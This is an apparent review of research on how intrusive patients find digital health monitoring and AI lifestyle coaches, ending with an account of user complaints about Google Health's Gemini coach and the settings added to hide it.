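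## Surveys of how much benefit patients want in return for intrusion

Oikonomidi, Ravaud and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Patient Willingness to Adopt Remote Digital Monitoring for Diabetes Management*, asked 1,010 adults with diabetes in 30 countries how much better an app would have to work for them to accept its intrusion, which the experiments on messages did not measure. Patients wanted more benefit from monitoring that they found more intrusive. But they disagreed so much about the same monitoring that it is hard to predict from an app's design whether a particular patient would accept it.

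### Thirty-six ways of being monitored

This was a vignette survey, in which people judge short invented scenarios whose features the researchers vary systematically. Each scenario combined three features:

- What the patient monitors. This was always blood sugar, with a wearable sensor, and physical activity, with a phone. Some scenarios added photographs of unusual meals, and others added photographs of everything eaten on one day in three.
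- Who responds, and when. In two versions, patients monitored themselves for a week before some or all appointments and discussed the results there. In the other four, monitoring was permanent and feedback came in real time. It came from the patient's own doctor, another professional, an AI that adjusted treatment, or an AI that adjusted treatment and also gave advice on exercise and food.
- Who handles the data, which was either a public body such as a hospital or a private company such as an insurer.

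These options combine to make 36 scenarios (3 × 6 × 2). Each participant saw up to three randomly chosen scenarios. This produced 2,860 assessments between February and July 2019, or about 78 per scenario.

For each scenario, participants said how effective the monitoring would have to be at reducing episodes of low blood sugar for them to choose it over their current monitoring. The five possible answers ranged from "much less effective" to "much more effective". Oikonomidi and colleagues call this the minimum required effectiveness, and a higher answer means the patient wants more benefit in return for accepting the monitoring. A second question asked the same about preventing eye complications, which take years to develop.

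In 34% of assessments, participants would accept monitoring that was as good as or worse than their own. In 31% they wanted it to be somewhat better, and in 36% much better (the figures are rounded). The answers about eye complications were almost the same, at 32%, 32% and 35%.

The first group may have been willing to accept intrusion without a health benefit because a sensor could still save them trouble. Insulin users made up 72% of participants, and many people on insulin already check their blood sugar several times a day. Someone with no illness who downloads a diet app has no such chore to get rid of, so they might want more in return.

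The 36% is also hard to interpret because the scale had no option for people who would refuse the monitoring however well it worked. Those people would probably have chosen "much more effective", as would people who would accept the monitoring for a large benefit. The survey didn't define "much more" numerically, so nobody can check whether the modest gains in the trials of whole apps would be enough.

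### The same scenario, opposite answers

In 34 of the 36 scenarios, at least a quarter of participants would accept the monitoring with no added benefit, while at least another quarter wanted it to be much more effective. If the details of the scenarios made no difference to the answers, about 33 scenarios would still show this split, and the rest would miss it by chance.

The details mattered a little in the statistical model, but differences between patients mattered more. Participants who didn't use insulin wanted much more effective monitoring in 30% of assessments, compared with 42% for those with an insulin pump. Oikonomidi and colleagues suggest that people on insulin already have more work to do and are less willing to take on extra.

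### What a point of intrusiveness costs

Participants also rated how intrusive each scenario would be in their daily life, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Each extra point went with an odds ratio of 1.44 for requiring more benefit. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 1.44 means that the odds rise by 44%. The scale has four steps between its lowest and highest ratings, and the increases multiply:

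$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad 1.44^4 \approx 4.3$$

If a patient has a 20% chance of demanding much more effective monitoring when a scenario doesn't feel intrusive at all, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. If the scenario felt extremely intrusive, the odds would be 0.25 × 4.3 = 1.08, which is a probability of about 52%. The odds are 4.3 times as high, but the probability is only about 2.6 times as high. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.29 to 1.60, so the multiplier for the odds across the whole scale could be from about 2.8 to 6.6.

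This calculation assumes that the step from "not at all" to "a little" counts as much as the step from "very" to "extremely". The model also assumes that each factor has the same effect at every level of required benefit, but Oikonomidi and colleagues found that this didn't hold for some factors. They consider the average odds ratios reliable, but not the estimated effect on any one answer.

The odds ratio also does not prove that intrusiveness caused people to demand more benefit. The researchers randomised the scenarios but not how intrusive people found them, and each person gave both ratings in the same sitting. Someone who simply disliked a scenario might have marked it down on both questions.

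The full model, which included intrusiveness, scenario features and patient characteristics, had a pseudo-R² of only 0.04. Pseudo-R² measures how much a model improves on one that uses none of these factors, where 0 means no improvement. So although the average link between intrusiveness and required benefit is fairly certain, it is nearly useless for predicting what one patient will say.

### Which features felt intrusive

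A companion paper, reprinted in a doctoral thesis by Oikonomidi (2021), *Willingness to adopt digital behavior change interventions in people with chronic conditions*, analyses the intrusiveness ratings themselves. Participants rated 40% of the scenarios they saw as very or extremely intrusive. For individual scenarios the figure ranged from 15% to 53%. The table shows how much each feature added to the rating, next to its odds ratio for requiring more benefit against low blood sugar:

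| Feature | Change in intrusiveness (points on the 1–5 scale) | Odds ratio for requiring more benefit, at the same rated intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing all food, one day in three | +0.34 | 1.33 |
| Photographing unusual meals | +0.25 | 1.37 |
| Real-time feedback from own doctor | +0.25 | 1.38 |
| Real-time feedback from another professional | +0.18 | 1.64 |
| Real-time AI feedback on treatment | +0.08 (not significant) | 1.52 |
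| Real-time AI feedback on treatment and lifestyle | not in final model | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Public instead of private data handling | −0.15 | not in final model |

The food rows are compared with blood sugar and activity monitoring alone, and the feedback rows with a week of monitoring before an appointment.

Food monitoring added the most. All three scenarios that more than half of participants found very or extremely intrusive combined regular food photographs with real-time feedback from a human. Having the public sector handle the data helped a little. *Responsible design of an AI system for health behavior change*, a small study of a coaching app's design, reports a similar view from one participant, who would accept a push to change from a healthcare provider's app but not from a commercial one.

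These effects are small. Going from the least to the most intrusive combination in the table adds 0.34 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.74 points, less than one step on the scale. Counting only the effect of this increase in intrusiveness, the odds of requiring more benefit would rise by a factor of about 1.3. The figure of 4.3 compares people who find monitoring extremely intrusive with people who don't mind it, and a developer can't expect to close that gap by removing the food photographs.

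People who felt burned out by managing their diabetes rated monitoring as more intrusive, and people who already used digital health tools rated it as less intrusive. But the model explained only 9% of the variation in ratings.

### Does AI feedback cost more?

Real-time AI feedback on treatment raised the benefit that patients required (odds ratio 1.52). AI feedback on both treatment and lifestyle did not clearly do so (odds ratio 1.18, confidence interval 0.89 to 1.58). These two results do not establish that patients are wary of software that changes their medicines but relaxed about software that gives lifestyle advice, because the second type of feedback also covered treatment.

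The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because in both versions the AI changed the treatment. The second version only added lifestyle advice, which wouldn't make the treatment changes any safer. Some patients may have valued the added advice, but the two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the difference could also be due to chance. No scenario offered AI lifestyle advice on its own, which is what most AI lifestyle apps provide.

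The odds ratios for AI also exclude any effect of AI on intrusiveness, because the model compares scenarios that participants rated as equally intrusive. If AI feedback bothered people by making them feel watched, most of that effect would appear in the figure of 1.44 per point of intrusiveness. The 1.52 reflects other reasons patients wanted more benefit, perhaps the loss of regular appointments, which the permanent monitoring replaced, or doubts about safety.

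Feedback from a patient's own doctor felt more intrusive than AI feedback but had a smaller remaining effect, so adding the two parts together gives a fairer comparison. On a rough calculation from the two papers, the combined odds ratio is about 1.5 for the doctor and 1.6 for AI feedback on treatment, which is practically the same. Patients seem to want extra benefit for any permanent monitoring with real-time treatment feedback, whether a doctor or AI provides it.

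### Four reasons patients gave

After rating the scenarios, 709 participants explained what they found intrusive or how monitoring would affect their lives. Oikonomidi and a colleague sorted the answers into four groups, and one person could give several reasons.

Burden came up most often, with 468 people mentioning it. It included practical work, such as photographing food on top of measuring blood sugar and injecting insulin at every meal. It also included unwanted attention, since a sensor on the arm or a phone held over a restaurant meal can reveal a diagnosis to strangers.

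Almost as many (440) mentioned control, which also often came up in interviews with app users. Some wanted to be able to block feedback from their doctor, and others feared criticism of what they ate. A 47-year-old woman said a sensor made her feel "constantly under surveillance". A minor slip barely affects an HbA1c result, but a sensor records it the same day.

Fewer people (206) worried about data safety, including leaks, marketing, and insurers making money from their records. Only 34 mentioned dehumanised care, including a 46-year-old woman who felt like a "lab rat".

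The order of these reasons depends partly on the questions. One question was about how monitoring would affect "family, social, and professional life", which prompts patients to mention burden and embarrassment more than data. But the answers still show that protecting data would not address most of the complaints.

### Human and AI advisers in other surveys

Oikonomidi and colleagues found that AI feedback felt less intrusive than feedback from a professional, and suggest that this may be because people don't expect software to judge them. A larger experiment by Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, seems to contradict this. They asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine seeking help for unexplained symptoms. Participants perceived the least privacy invasion with a human doctor, more with a doctor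 who used AI, and the most with a chatbot alone.

The two results can both be true because the surveys asked about different things. Riedl and colleagues asked whether people feared that the conversation was less confidential than they would like. Oikonomidi asked how intrusive permanent monitoring would be in daily life. A patient might trust a doctor more than a chatbot to keep a secret, and still not want the doctor to see everything they eat.

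Riedl's participants may also have exaggerated the difference. Each judged all 12 scenarios, which varied only in the adviser and the branch of medicine, so they could easily tell what the researchers were comparing. They answered in 2022, when few people had used an LLM for health advice.

Riedl and colleagues also report that people who perceived more invasion were less willing to disclose information, while invasion had no clear effect on whether they would follow the advice. The disclosure result is plausible and would matter for any app that relies on honest answers, but the model behind it looks unstable. It explains 99% of the variation in disclosure, which is implausibly high for survey answers, and it implies that distrust makes people disclose more once trust is taken into account.

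Preferences also depend on the task. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, a 2026 survey, half of the patients preferred AI for collecting and tracking data, and a third preferred it for interpreting data. A professional was preferred by 35% for treatment decisions and by 48% for personal reflection. Lifestyle advice involves both tracking data, such as step counts, and personal reflection, such as why someone drinks.

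Labelling advice as AI-written may change how people rate it, but the evidence is mixed. Hofer and colleagues cite research in which people rated identical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it had an AI label, but they also cite conflicting results from a study of exercise messages.

*Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* found that people who had received coaching generally accepted both human and AI coaches, but were typically more engaged and satisfied with human ones. Most of the studies were small and early, and their designs differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

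### Choice experiments from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys mostly use discrete choice experiments. Participants choose repeatedly between two or more invented products, and researchers work out how much each feature affected the choices. A common measure of a feature's importance is

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{value of best version} - \text{value of worst version}}{\text{sum of these differences over all features}}$$

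*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 such experiments on health AI, covering 30 uses. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30. Researchers included privacy in 14, and it ranked last in eight of those and first in none. Four of the eight last places come from a single study.

In *Unravelling Public Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health Applications*, Vo, Woode and colleagues surveyed 1,176 Australians about phone apps for heart disease and depression. Accuracy mattered most to respondents, followed by the involvement of a human doctor. They preferred not to share even anonymised data about depression, but showed no clear preference about heart disease data. Sensitivity about sharing data therefore seems to depend on the condition, which could matter for an app that asks about drinking as well as walking.

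People may mind intrusion despite these rankings. Privacy in these experiments mostly means what happens to data, which was only the third most common complaint among the diabetes patients. The importance of each factor also depends on the range of options offered. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which accuracy varied from 60% to 100% while the time for a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes, which gave accuracy more room to affect the choice.

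Researchers may also leave a feature out of the choices they offer because everyone wants it. For *Features of mHealth Apps for Tobacco Cessation Important to Black Adults* (2026), Enyioha, Gorstein and colleagues surveyed 901 Black tobacco users in the United States. The researchers treated the option to stay anonymous as a basic requirement, so they did not include it in the choices. Personalisation, such as setting reminders or uploading one's own goals, accounted for 13% of the influence on respondents' choices. Equal shares among the seven features would be about 14%, so respondents cared about personalisation roughly as much as the average feature.

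A choice experiment has directly tested control, which is one aspect of intrusion. Wang, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centric Requirements Prioritization in mHealth Applications*, asked 186 people with chronic conditions about apps that adapt themselves to the user. Participants preferred to control the changes and wanted them small and infrequent. They were generally less keen on versions that involved a caregiver. The results suggest that constant adaptation, which developers tend to present as an advantage, can make an app less appealing. However, the experiment concerned changes to the app's interface, so it doesn't show how people would feel about advice that keeps changing.

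### What stated preferences can predict

These surveys all measure stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* (Szinay, Cameron and colleagues, 2021) explains that such methods are useful when there is no data on real behaviour, for example because the product doesn't exist yet. They are better at comparing features than at predicting how many people will use an app.

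Hewage, Senanayake and colleagues (2025) surveyed 302 Australians with chronic heart disease in *Preferences for Mobile App Features*. Respondents most wanted an app that measured their blood pressure and heart rhythm and then recommended what to do, which suggests that many patients want advice as well as measurements. The study's model predicted that 84% would adopt an app with the most basic version of every feature, and 92% would adopt one with all the preferred features. Going by the options in the survey, the basic app would have no monitoring, health education or symptom diary. It is hard to believe that 84% of heart patients would use it, and there is no reason to trust the 92% figure more.

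Oikonomidi and colleagues point out that earlier research has checked vignette answers against real behaviour, including how doctors practise. Zhang and colleagues report that none of the 28 experiments on health AI did this. Participants also cannot easily predict what living with an app will be like. They can imagine photographing lunch, but after four months the task may have become either a habit or unbearable.

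The sample probably makes acceptance look too high as well. Oikonomidi and colleagues recruited mostly online, and 57% of those who answered the question already used digital health tools regularly. Of the 1,577 people who agreed to take part, 36% didn't assess any scenarios.

A better test would be to ask patients to rate a monitoring plan, offer it to them at random with or without the features they disliked, and record who was still using it six months later. Until someone does that, the scenarios may be most useful in the clinic. Oikonomidi and colleagues suggest that doctors show patients similar descriptions and let them choose, so that a patient who hates photographing food can say so before starting to use the app.

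## What users say in interviews

Interviews are better than surveys at showing what people object to in an AI lifestyle app and why. *User Acceptability and Adoption of AI-Generated Lifestyle Intervention Recommendations* (July 2026) is the broadest recent overview of this research, and it also covers questionnaires and trials. It reviews how people respond to lifestyle advice that an AI system has composed for them. Ma, Sui and colleagues screened 8,570 records and found only 21 qualifying studies, 17 of them from 2025 or 2026. The studies had between 2 and 366 participants.

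Most of these studies measured whether people liked the advice. Thirteen assessed things like satisfaction, quality or persuasiveness. Only four, including the trial of the sleep coach HealthGuru, measured whether people followed the advice in daily life, and only over short periods. The review leaves out apps that pick from a fixed set of messages, as DIAMANTE did, so most of it concerns LLMs.

Ma and colleagues list 13 factors that seem to affect whether people accept AI advice. Some concern the system, such as how well it adapts, how reliable it is and how much control users have. Others concern whether the advice fits the person's life, is practical, correct and well explained, has the right tone, and varies. The user's trust, motivation and willingness to explain their situation also matter, as do time, money, family and culture.

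Several of the 13 factors are close to intrusiveness, though none is called that. People preferred suggestions to commands, got tired of repetition and wanted some control over how often advice arrived. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and comments, and Ma and colleagues warn that the factors are not proven causes. Personalisation has the most experimental support, but even those results conflict. In a Vietnamese survey of 265 adults under 40, people who found the advice more personalised were not significantly keener to use it. The credibility of the platform and the value of the advice mattered more.

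### Orders and strict coaches

Some people object to being told to do things they already want to do. For *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 health-app users aged 20 to 36, recruited in 2022 through the website of Stanford University's psychiatry department. One participant thought of exercise as an investment in themselves and wanted it to be voluntary. Being told by an app to do it "right now" made them "feel like a robot".

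Another young adult, who already slept badly, thought that a message from an app telling her to go to bed would make her so anxious that she'd stay up until three in the morning. She took part in one of two online focus groups that Aboueldahab, Damaschi and colleagues (2025) held with 15 people aged 25 to 34, 12 of them men, for *Exploring Young Adults' Attitudes Toward AI-Driven mHealth Apps*. Like most of the group, she was imagining an AI app rather than describing one she had used.

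Albers et al. (2022), in *Users’ needs for a digital smoking cessation application*, collected written comments from far more people after they had tried a virtual coach. The 671 smokers had up to five conversations with a chatbot called Sam over at least nine days. Each time, Sam gave them a task chosen at random from a list of 24, such as making a rule about not smoking. Those who finished then watched short videos about features the coach might have and wrote down what they thought.

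One of these features was a help button for evenings when the user was struggling to do planned exercise. One participant objected that "this kind of hand holding is not healthy or helpful" for adults. Another welcomed it because they sometimes needed "a little kick or nudge". People were less keen on the coach advising them to see their family doctor. On a scale from −5 to 5, they gave this advice an average rating below zero when it came at the start of an attempt to quit. Some said they wanted to decide for themselves whether to involve a doctor.

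In *Personalized Coaching for Lifestyle Behavior Change through Large Language Models*, Meywirth, Janson and Söllner showed eight people aged 25 to 34 a sample conversation with an LLM coach about diet and exercise, then interviewed them for 20 to 30 minutes. One wanted a "very strict" coach who would push them, but another rejected a "paternalistic attitude" towards an occasional soft drink, which they didn't consider a problem.

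These two people may disagree less than it seems, because the first had asked for strictness and the second objected to criticism of a habit they had never asked for help with. All eight interviewees said autonomy was important. An app that asked users which style they prefer would therefore have to ask about each habit separately.

### Early choices that steer later advice

Many apps begin by asking about goals, which can make people nervous about their answers. In *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process With Digitalized Motivational Interviewing*, Nurmi, Knittle and colleagues (2020) watched Finnish adults try an exercise app called Precious in 2016. They asked people to say their thoughts aloud, usually for about half an hour, and analysed ten people's comments. Precious first lists 20 things a person might want from life, such as less stress or more contact with others, and uses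 the answers to tailor its suggestions.

One participant chose "stay healthy" as a goal and immediately expected the app to recommend yoga and long walks, which they didn't like. They wondered if a goal about facing challenges would have led to something more fun. Another asked how much it would matter if they chose the wrong goal. A third was asked about his plans to be active and took the question as a hint that he should change.

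All the app's tools actually stayed available whatever people chose, and its designers planned for it to ask inactive users whether their earlier choices still suited them. But users can't see these safeguards in their first half hour, and several judged Precious by other apps they had used that set goals for them. If this worry leads people to pick goals according to the advice they expect, the app will have less information about what they really want.

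### Being judged

A short message from an app can make people feel judged. One Precious tester recalled another sports app that notified them when they had missed a training session, which made them "feel somehow bad". The message was presumably accurate, and the tester already knew they hadn't trained.

People disagree about whether software judges them. One smoker in the study by Albers et al. asked about the help button, "Will the ai try to act as my friend and scold me?" Another found it less embarrassing to admit failures to a virtual coach than to a person. Although they had more to be scolded about, heavier smokers were more willing to discuss with the coach why they kept missing their exercise goals (a correlation of 0.41), perhaps because they felt a greater need for help.

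Freedom from judgment can also make an app less effective. A woman in one of Aboueldahab and colleagues' groups thought she could tell an app about a broken diet without fearing its reaction. But she also imagined thinking "Who cares" about confessing a binge on sweets to a phone. She thought admitting it to a nutritionist would be harder and might make her put in more effort. One of the smokers said it was "more ok" to let down a fake person than someone they cared about.

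The six Dutch heart patients interviewed by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had a different reason to feel criticised. Their hospital already monitored them remotely and usually contacted them only when a reading was outside the healthy range, so they came to associate contact with bad news. Some lost weight by following medical advice and were annoyed when the system treated the loss as a possible warning sign. The patients wanted encouragement while they were well, which they could read when they liked, but they also wanted fewer reminders of their illness. It would be hard to provide the encouragement without adding to the reminders.

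### Being watched

Some people object to being watched even if nothing bad comes of it. One app user interviewed by Ryan and colleagues doubted that sharing her data would lead to anything worse than targeted advertising. She still disliked it on principle, because she wanted her daily life to be her own and didn't want to feel "tracked all the time".

Users' willingness to share data also depends on the type of data. In *Artificial intelligence-informed mobile mental health apps for young people*, Götzl, Hiller and colleagues (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 666 Germans aged 16 to 25. Most agreed to share step counts, heart rate and sleep with an AI app, but most refused to let it record conversations or background noise, or analyse their text messages. In a separate focus group, a young man was willing to tell an app how stressed he was but not why, which could limit an LLM coach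 that works better when users give their reasons.

People's views also depend on who recommends the app and who handles the data. Several of the people Ryan and colleagues interviewed said they would share more with an app that a doctor had recommended, and one said they probably wouldn't question the data collection if their therapist had suggested the app and it helped. Some trusted large technology companies to keep data safe because of their size and reputation, while others distrusted them because they had made so much money from personal data.

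### Setting the degree of personalisation

Götzl and colleagues also held two online focus groups about a planned mental health app in 2020, with eight people aged 15 to 20. All eight wanted control over how far the AI personalised the app. One called this "personalized personalization", meaning that users decide, ideally when they first open the app, when it should start adapting to them and how much. Two wanted to be able to change their minds later, for example by having the app suggest an exercise again after they had dismissed it.

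Two others suggested that the AI should wait to give advice until it was "smart enough", because poor early suggestions would put them off. Waiting would spare people some bad advice, but the app would collect data for a while without giving anything in return.

A single personalisation setting would therefore combine at least two choices: how much the app records and how openly it uses what it has recorded. The woman who disliked being tracked would want the app to record less. Someone who doesn't mind a sleep sensor, but hates messages about last night's sleep, would want it to use the data less openly. If users can change only how openly the app uses their data, it can look discreet while recording as much as before.

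Other interviewees wanted simpler controls. Meywirth and colleagues' participants asked to be able to adjust or switch off notifications, and liked the idea of changing the coach's tone from day to day. The Precious testers valued setting their own daily step goal. One who wasn't very active said she would set it low so she could reach it.

However, control can become a chore. Two of the Precious testers thought 20 life goals were too many to choose from, and another worried that so many options would overwhelm older people. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues' imagined system had a button that let patients check their data before sending it to the hospital, but the patients didn't want the button. If the system took measurements automatically, they preferred it to send them automatically too. People seem to like controls that change what an app does but dislike having to approve each routine step.

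Timing is the hardest thing to standardize across users. When Albers et al. proposed a planning session with the coach on Sundays, one participant preferred Fridays. Another liked the idea of planning each morning but started work at 6:30. Some wanted no schedule and would rather contact the coach when they had a craving.

### What eight people can establish

It is tempting to read "all eight wanted control" as evidence that nearly everyone does. Suppose that a share $q$ of young people don't want such control. The chance that a random sample of eight contains none of them is $(1-q)^8$, which is still 5% when $q$ is fairly large:

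$$(1-q)^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.31$$

Even when all eight people in a group agree, almost a third of young people could feel differently. The uncertainty is greater here because the eight participants came from the researchers' personal networks and could hear each other's answers.

A small sample can be enough to reveal an objection. If one user in ten has a particular complaint, eight interviews with randomly chosen users have a 57% chance of including at least one of them, and 21 interviews have an 89% chance. One clear account, such as that of the app user who felt like a robot, can show that a reaction is possible and explain how it comes about, but it can't show how common the reaction is.

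These samples weren't random, and most of them, like the trials, probably missed people who dislike such apps. Meywirth and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and accepted only people who were interested in using an LLM to improve their fitness or diet. Ryan and colleagues interviewed people who had used health apps and paid them $50. Both teams stopped when new interviews brought up no new themes, which is reasonable but shows only that they had heard most of what people like their participants would say. Nearly everyone in these two studies and the two sets of focus groups was under 37.

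The smoking study was large enough to count comments by topic. About 14% were about whether a feature would provide help, advice or learning, the most frequent topic. Fewer than 2% were about how friendly or supportive the coach or another person seemed, and these included praise as well as complaints about condescension. Most smokers may not have felt patronised, or they may not have mentioned it because nobody asked. The percentages are rough because two researchers who sorted the same 100 comments agreed only moderately on the most detailed categories.

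Better figures on intrusiveness may already exist. Ryan and colleagues found comments about it in 19 of their 21 interviews, in the section on AI wellbeing tools at work, but left those results for a later paper.

### Does the feeling wear off?

The heart patients, who had experience of being monitored, gave the most detailed account of how invasiveness might change over time. Soon after their diagnosis, they had measured their weight, blood pressure and heart rate five times a week and typed the results into an app. Five of the six had since seen their condition settle, so they did this only once a week.

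Nieuwenhuys and colleagues then asked the patients to picture their first day in the imagined home full of sensors. One researcher asked the questions while another drew the answers, and the patients could correct or add to the drawings. This helped them think through an ordinary day, including what would happen when family visited, but the system they were describing had not been built.

Interviewees expected the feeling of invasion to fade with habit, but they thought the system would feel worse the more it disrupted their routines. They thought several devices around the house would bother them more than one device in one place, because they would feel watched in more rooms. Several said they could accept more invasive monitoring if their doctor or nurse explained why their safety required it. One added that the amount of monitoring should match the severity of the illness.

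The expectation that invasiveness fades was partly based on experience, since one patient had minded the existing monitoring more at the beginning. But over the same period most patients had gone from five measurements a week to one, so they may have minded less because they were measuring less often. The researchers also asked patients to imagine the first day, which could have drawn attention to early discomfort. And getting used to a scale and a blood pressure cuff is weak evidence that patients would get used to a house full of sensors. One patient thought more intrusive technology would take more effort to get used to.

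A clinician's explanation probably works differently from habit. It gives the patient a reason to put up with a sensor, though the sensor may feel just as invasive. This fits the survey of diabetes patients, who wanted more benefit in return for more intrusion. But Nieuwenhuys and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients refused a camera at home even when promised a 20% improvement in detecting worsening illness.

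### Acceptance or resignation

If people stop complaining about monitoring, they may have accepted it, given up objecting or stopped noticing it. Many of the app users whom Ryan and colleagues interviewed had given up, though a company that looked only at its usage figures would mistake them for satisfied customers. They called the collection of their data "unavoidable" or "inevitable" but said they disliked it. One cared in theory about how their data was used but didn't really know what their apps collected. Ryan and colleagues connect these responses to what other researchers call digital resignation.

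The heart patients sounded closer to acceptance. One said they kept up the measurements partly out of obligation and partly because monitoring made them feel safe and listened to. Others were glad to have fewer hospital visits. But the patients also wanted any future system to be unobtrusive enough that they could forget about it and get on with their lives. This could mean they were comfortable with being monitored, or that they found it bearable only when they weren't thinking about it.

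None of these researchers offered long-standing users a version that worked equally well but recorded less, which would have been one way to tell acceptance of the monitoring from resignation to it. Users who were resigned to it would probably have switched, while those who had accepted it would have had little reason to.

Over time, users may feel less watched by an app but find it more tedious, and a single question about invasiveness could miss this change. One smoker said that curiosity had motivated them at first, "but that waned". A young woman in the German focus groups had given up on a nutrition app because listing everything she ate was exhausting.

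Some people quit an app before they can get used to it. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues cite a study of heart patients who monitored their lifestyle over a long period. Most of those who dropped out did so because of manual measurements, technical problems or poor usability, but some stopped because monitoring kept their minds on their illness. The six Dutch patients were all still using their hospital's system, and their clinicians had picked them as people who could talk about it well. The researchers therefore couldn't hear from anyone who had quit because the feeling got worse.

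## What happened when AI coaches reached the public

Most of the people in these interviews were judging an app they had imagined or tried only briefly. Customers have been using Google Health Coach since May 2026, and many have complained about it in public. Their complaints cover four faults: poor advice, unwanted presence, excessive memory and lack of control. In August, Google added a setting that hides the coach, which mostly addresses the unwanted presence.

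### From Fitbit to Google Health

Google began testing its AI coach with Fitbit Premium subscribers in 2025. On 19 May 2026 it turned the Fitbit app into Google Health, and most people got the new app through an automatic update, according to Google's guide to the changes. The coach itself requires a Premium subscription ($9.99 a month), a Fitbit or Pixel Watch, and the user's consent. But Google offers new and returning users a three-month trial and includes Premium in its AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions, so some people got the coach without setting out to buy one.

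The coach runs on Gemini, Google's LLM. It starts with a conversation about goals, injuries and daily routine, and can then draw up a weekly fitness plan. It also sends unprompted messages. Google's instructions describe one in the morning about sleep, one after a workout and a recap in the evening. In its launch announcement, Google promised "timely insights and nudges" on the Today tab, the app's redesigned home screen.

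Users have little choice over which data the coach can access. According to Google's page on coach data, turning it on gives it access to all the health and activity data in the user's account, including sleep, weight and menstrual cycles. This includes medical records if the user has separately agreed to import them. With permission, the app also collects the user's location in the background, even when they aren't using the coach, so that the coach can suggest a treadmill during a storm. Google deletes the location data after 30 days.

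### Odd advice and constant comments

One Reddit user told Fitbit's Gemini AI coach that their walks were slow because their dog kept stopping to sniff. The coach replied that it understood, and later asked if they could ditch the dog. TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* collected this and similar stories, including one from a parent whom the coach told to ditch a toddler. Another user said the coach suggested a day off every day.

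Some of the advice was poor because the data behind it was wrong. When a TechRadar journalist didn't wear the tracker for a day, the coach called it "a full recovery day with minimal movement". In TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’*, users said the app had logged workouts that never happened and recorded laundry as swimming. When one user took the tracker off for a couple of hours, the app logged the time as sleep. TechRadar asked Google whether the app was inventing workouts but had received no answer before publication. In another TechRadar report, other users complained about errors in their food logs.

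The coaches' comments could be unwelcome even when they were accurate. *Fitbit's new health coach is worse than my mom*, an Android Authority article, describes a trip to Romania during which the coach sent the writer a message after almost every walk, including a 13-minute stroll. Most messages did little more than describe the pace as brisk or easy, and by the end of the trip the writer had almost stopped looking at them. The researchers who ran the Kenyan trial of HIV reminders suspected that participants had largely stopped looking at their daily messages too, and people who do this may miss a message that matters.

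The coach also kept telling this writer to turn off screens and go to bed earlier. The writer already knew this, but was travelling and had trouble with anxiety. Explaining that to the coach seemed to help once, but the advice came back after a few more bad nights. Android Authority reported elsewhere that users had voted messages down or asked the coach to stop, apparently with no effect. Google's users were stating their irritation directly, whereas in HeartSteps, the walking app, it had to be inferred from step counts.

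### Remembering the wrong things

The best-documented complaint about memory comes from another reviewer, in Android Authority's *I've used Google Health for 2 months* (2026). The reviewer once asked the coach whether they could take magnesium and glutathione, an antioxidant supplement, together before bed. Almost every evening afterwards, the coach asked whether they were sticking to the routine. A colleague reported the same behaviour. The reviewer found no list of what the coach remembered and no way to delete it. They now think twice before asking it anything about health and take casual questions to the ordinary Gemini chatbot instead. This is a problem for a product whose advice is supposed to improve as people tell it more.

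Google had offered such a list in the preview. *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, its help page from that period, describes Coach Notes, where the coach stored details such as past injuries and favourite exercises. Users could read the notes and delete them all. In *Finally seeing some memory progress....?*, a forum thread by amymurray122, another user explains how to delete a single note. Deleting a conversation left its notes in place, so users who wanted something erased had to know to delete both.

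Deleting the notes didn't always work either. Spaceghostinme (2026), a user on Fitbit's forum, had minor surgery in November 2025 and was pleased when the coach allowed for it. By the end of March, the coach was still scheduling gentle weeks for recovery. The user told it several times to stop, then deleted every note about the surgery, but it still mentioned the surgery almost daily. In the same thread, a woman who lives at 7,200 feet said she got acclimatisation tips for months after a ten-day trip to sea level. Nothing she tried stopped them, but they eventually ended on their own.

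Spaceghostinme also had the opposite problem. They repeatedly told the coach which dumbbells they owned, but it went back to prescribing weights they didn't have. The coach kept temporary facts and lost lasting ones, so "excessive memory" describes only part of the fault. Users had no reliable way to correct what it remembered. In late May, Android Authority reported that Google was improving the coach's memory for user preferences. That could help with the dumbbells, but a better memory that users can't edit might make the magnesium problem worse.

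The reviewer's claim that nothing could make the coach forget may be slightly too strong. The June version of Google's page on coach data explains how to delete one or all conversations, and the reviewer doesn't mention trying this. But the page no longer mentions Coach Notes, and it doesn't say whether deleting a conversation also deletes what the coach learned from it.

### What hiding the coach fixes

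Version 5.06 of the app, released in mid-August, gave users two settings for the Today tab. Li reproduces the release notes in *Google Health 5.06 rolling out to control the Coach in Today tab*. "Standard", which remains the default, shows the coach's unprompted comments. "No Coach insights" replaces them with plain summaries of activity and sleep. Users can still ask the coach questions and follow a fitness plan in either setting. Kellen (2026), in *Google Health Update Lets You Get Rid of the Coach*, welcomed the change, having found that the coach turned up "at the oddest of times". According to TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* (2026), some people who had installed the update couldn't find the setting at first.

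Users could already turn the coach off altogether, through a separate privacy menu. The two controls do different things:

| Fault | Hiding the coach's insights | Turning the whole coach off |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice | Fewer mistakes on the Today tab, but no better answers or plans | Ends the advice, good and bad |
| Unwanted presence | Clears the Today tab; notifications have their own switch | Ends it |
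| Excessive memory | No change to what the coach remembers | The coach can't bring anything up, but Google keeps the stored data until the user deletes it |
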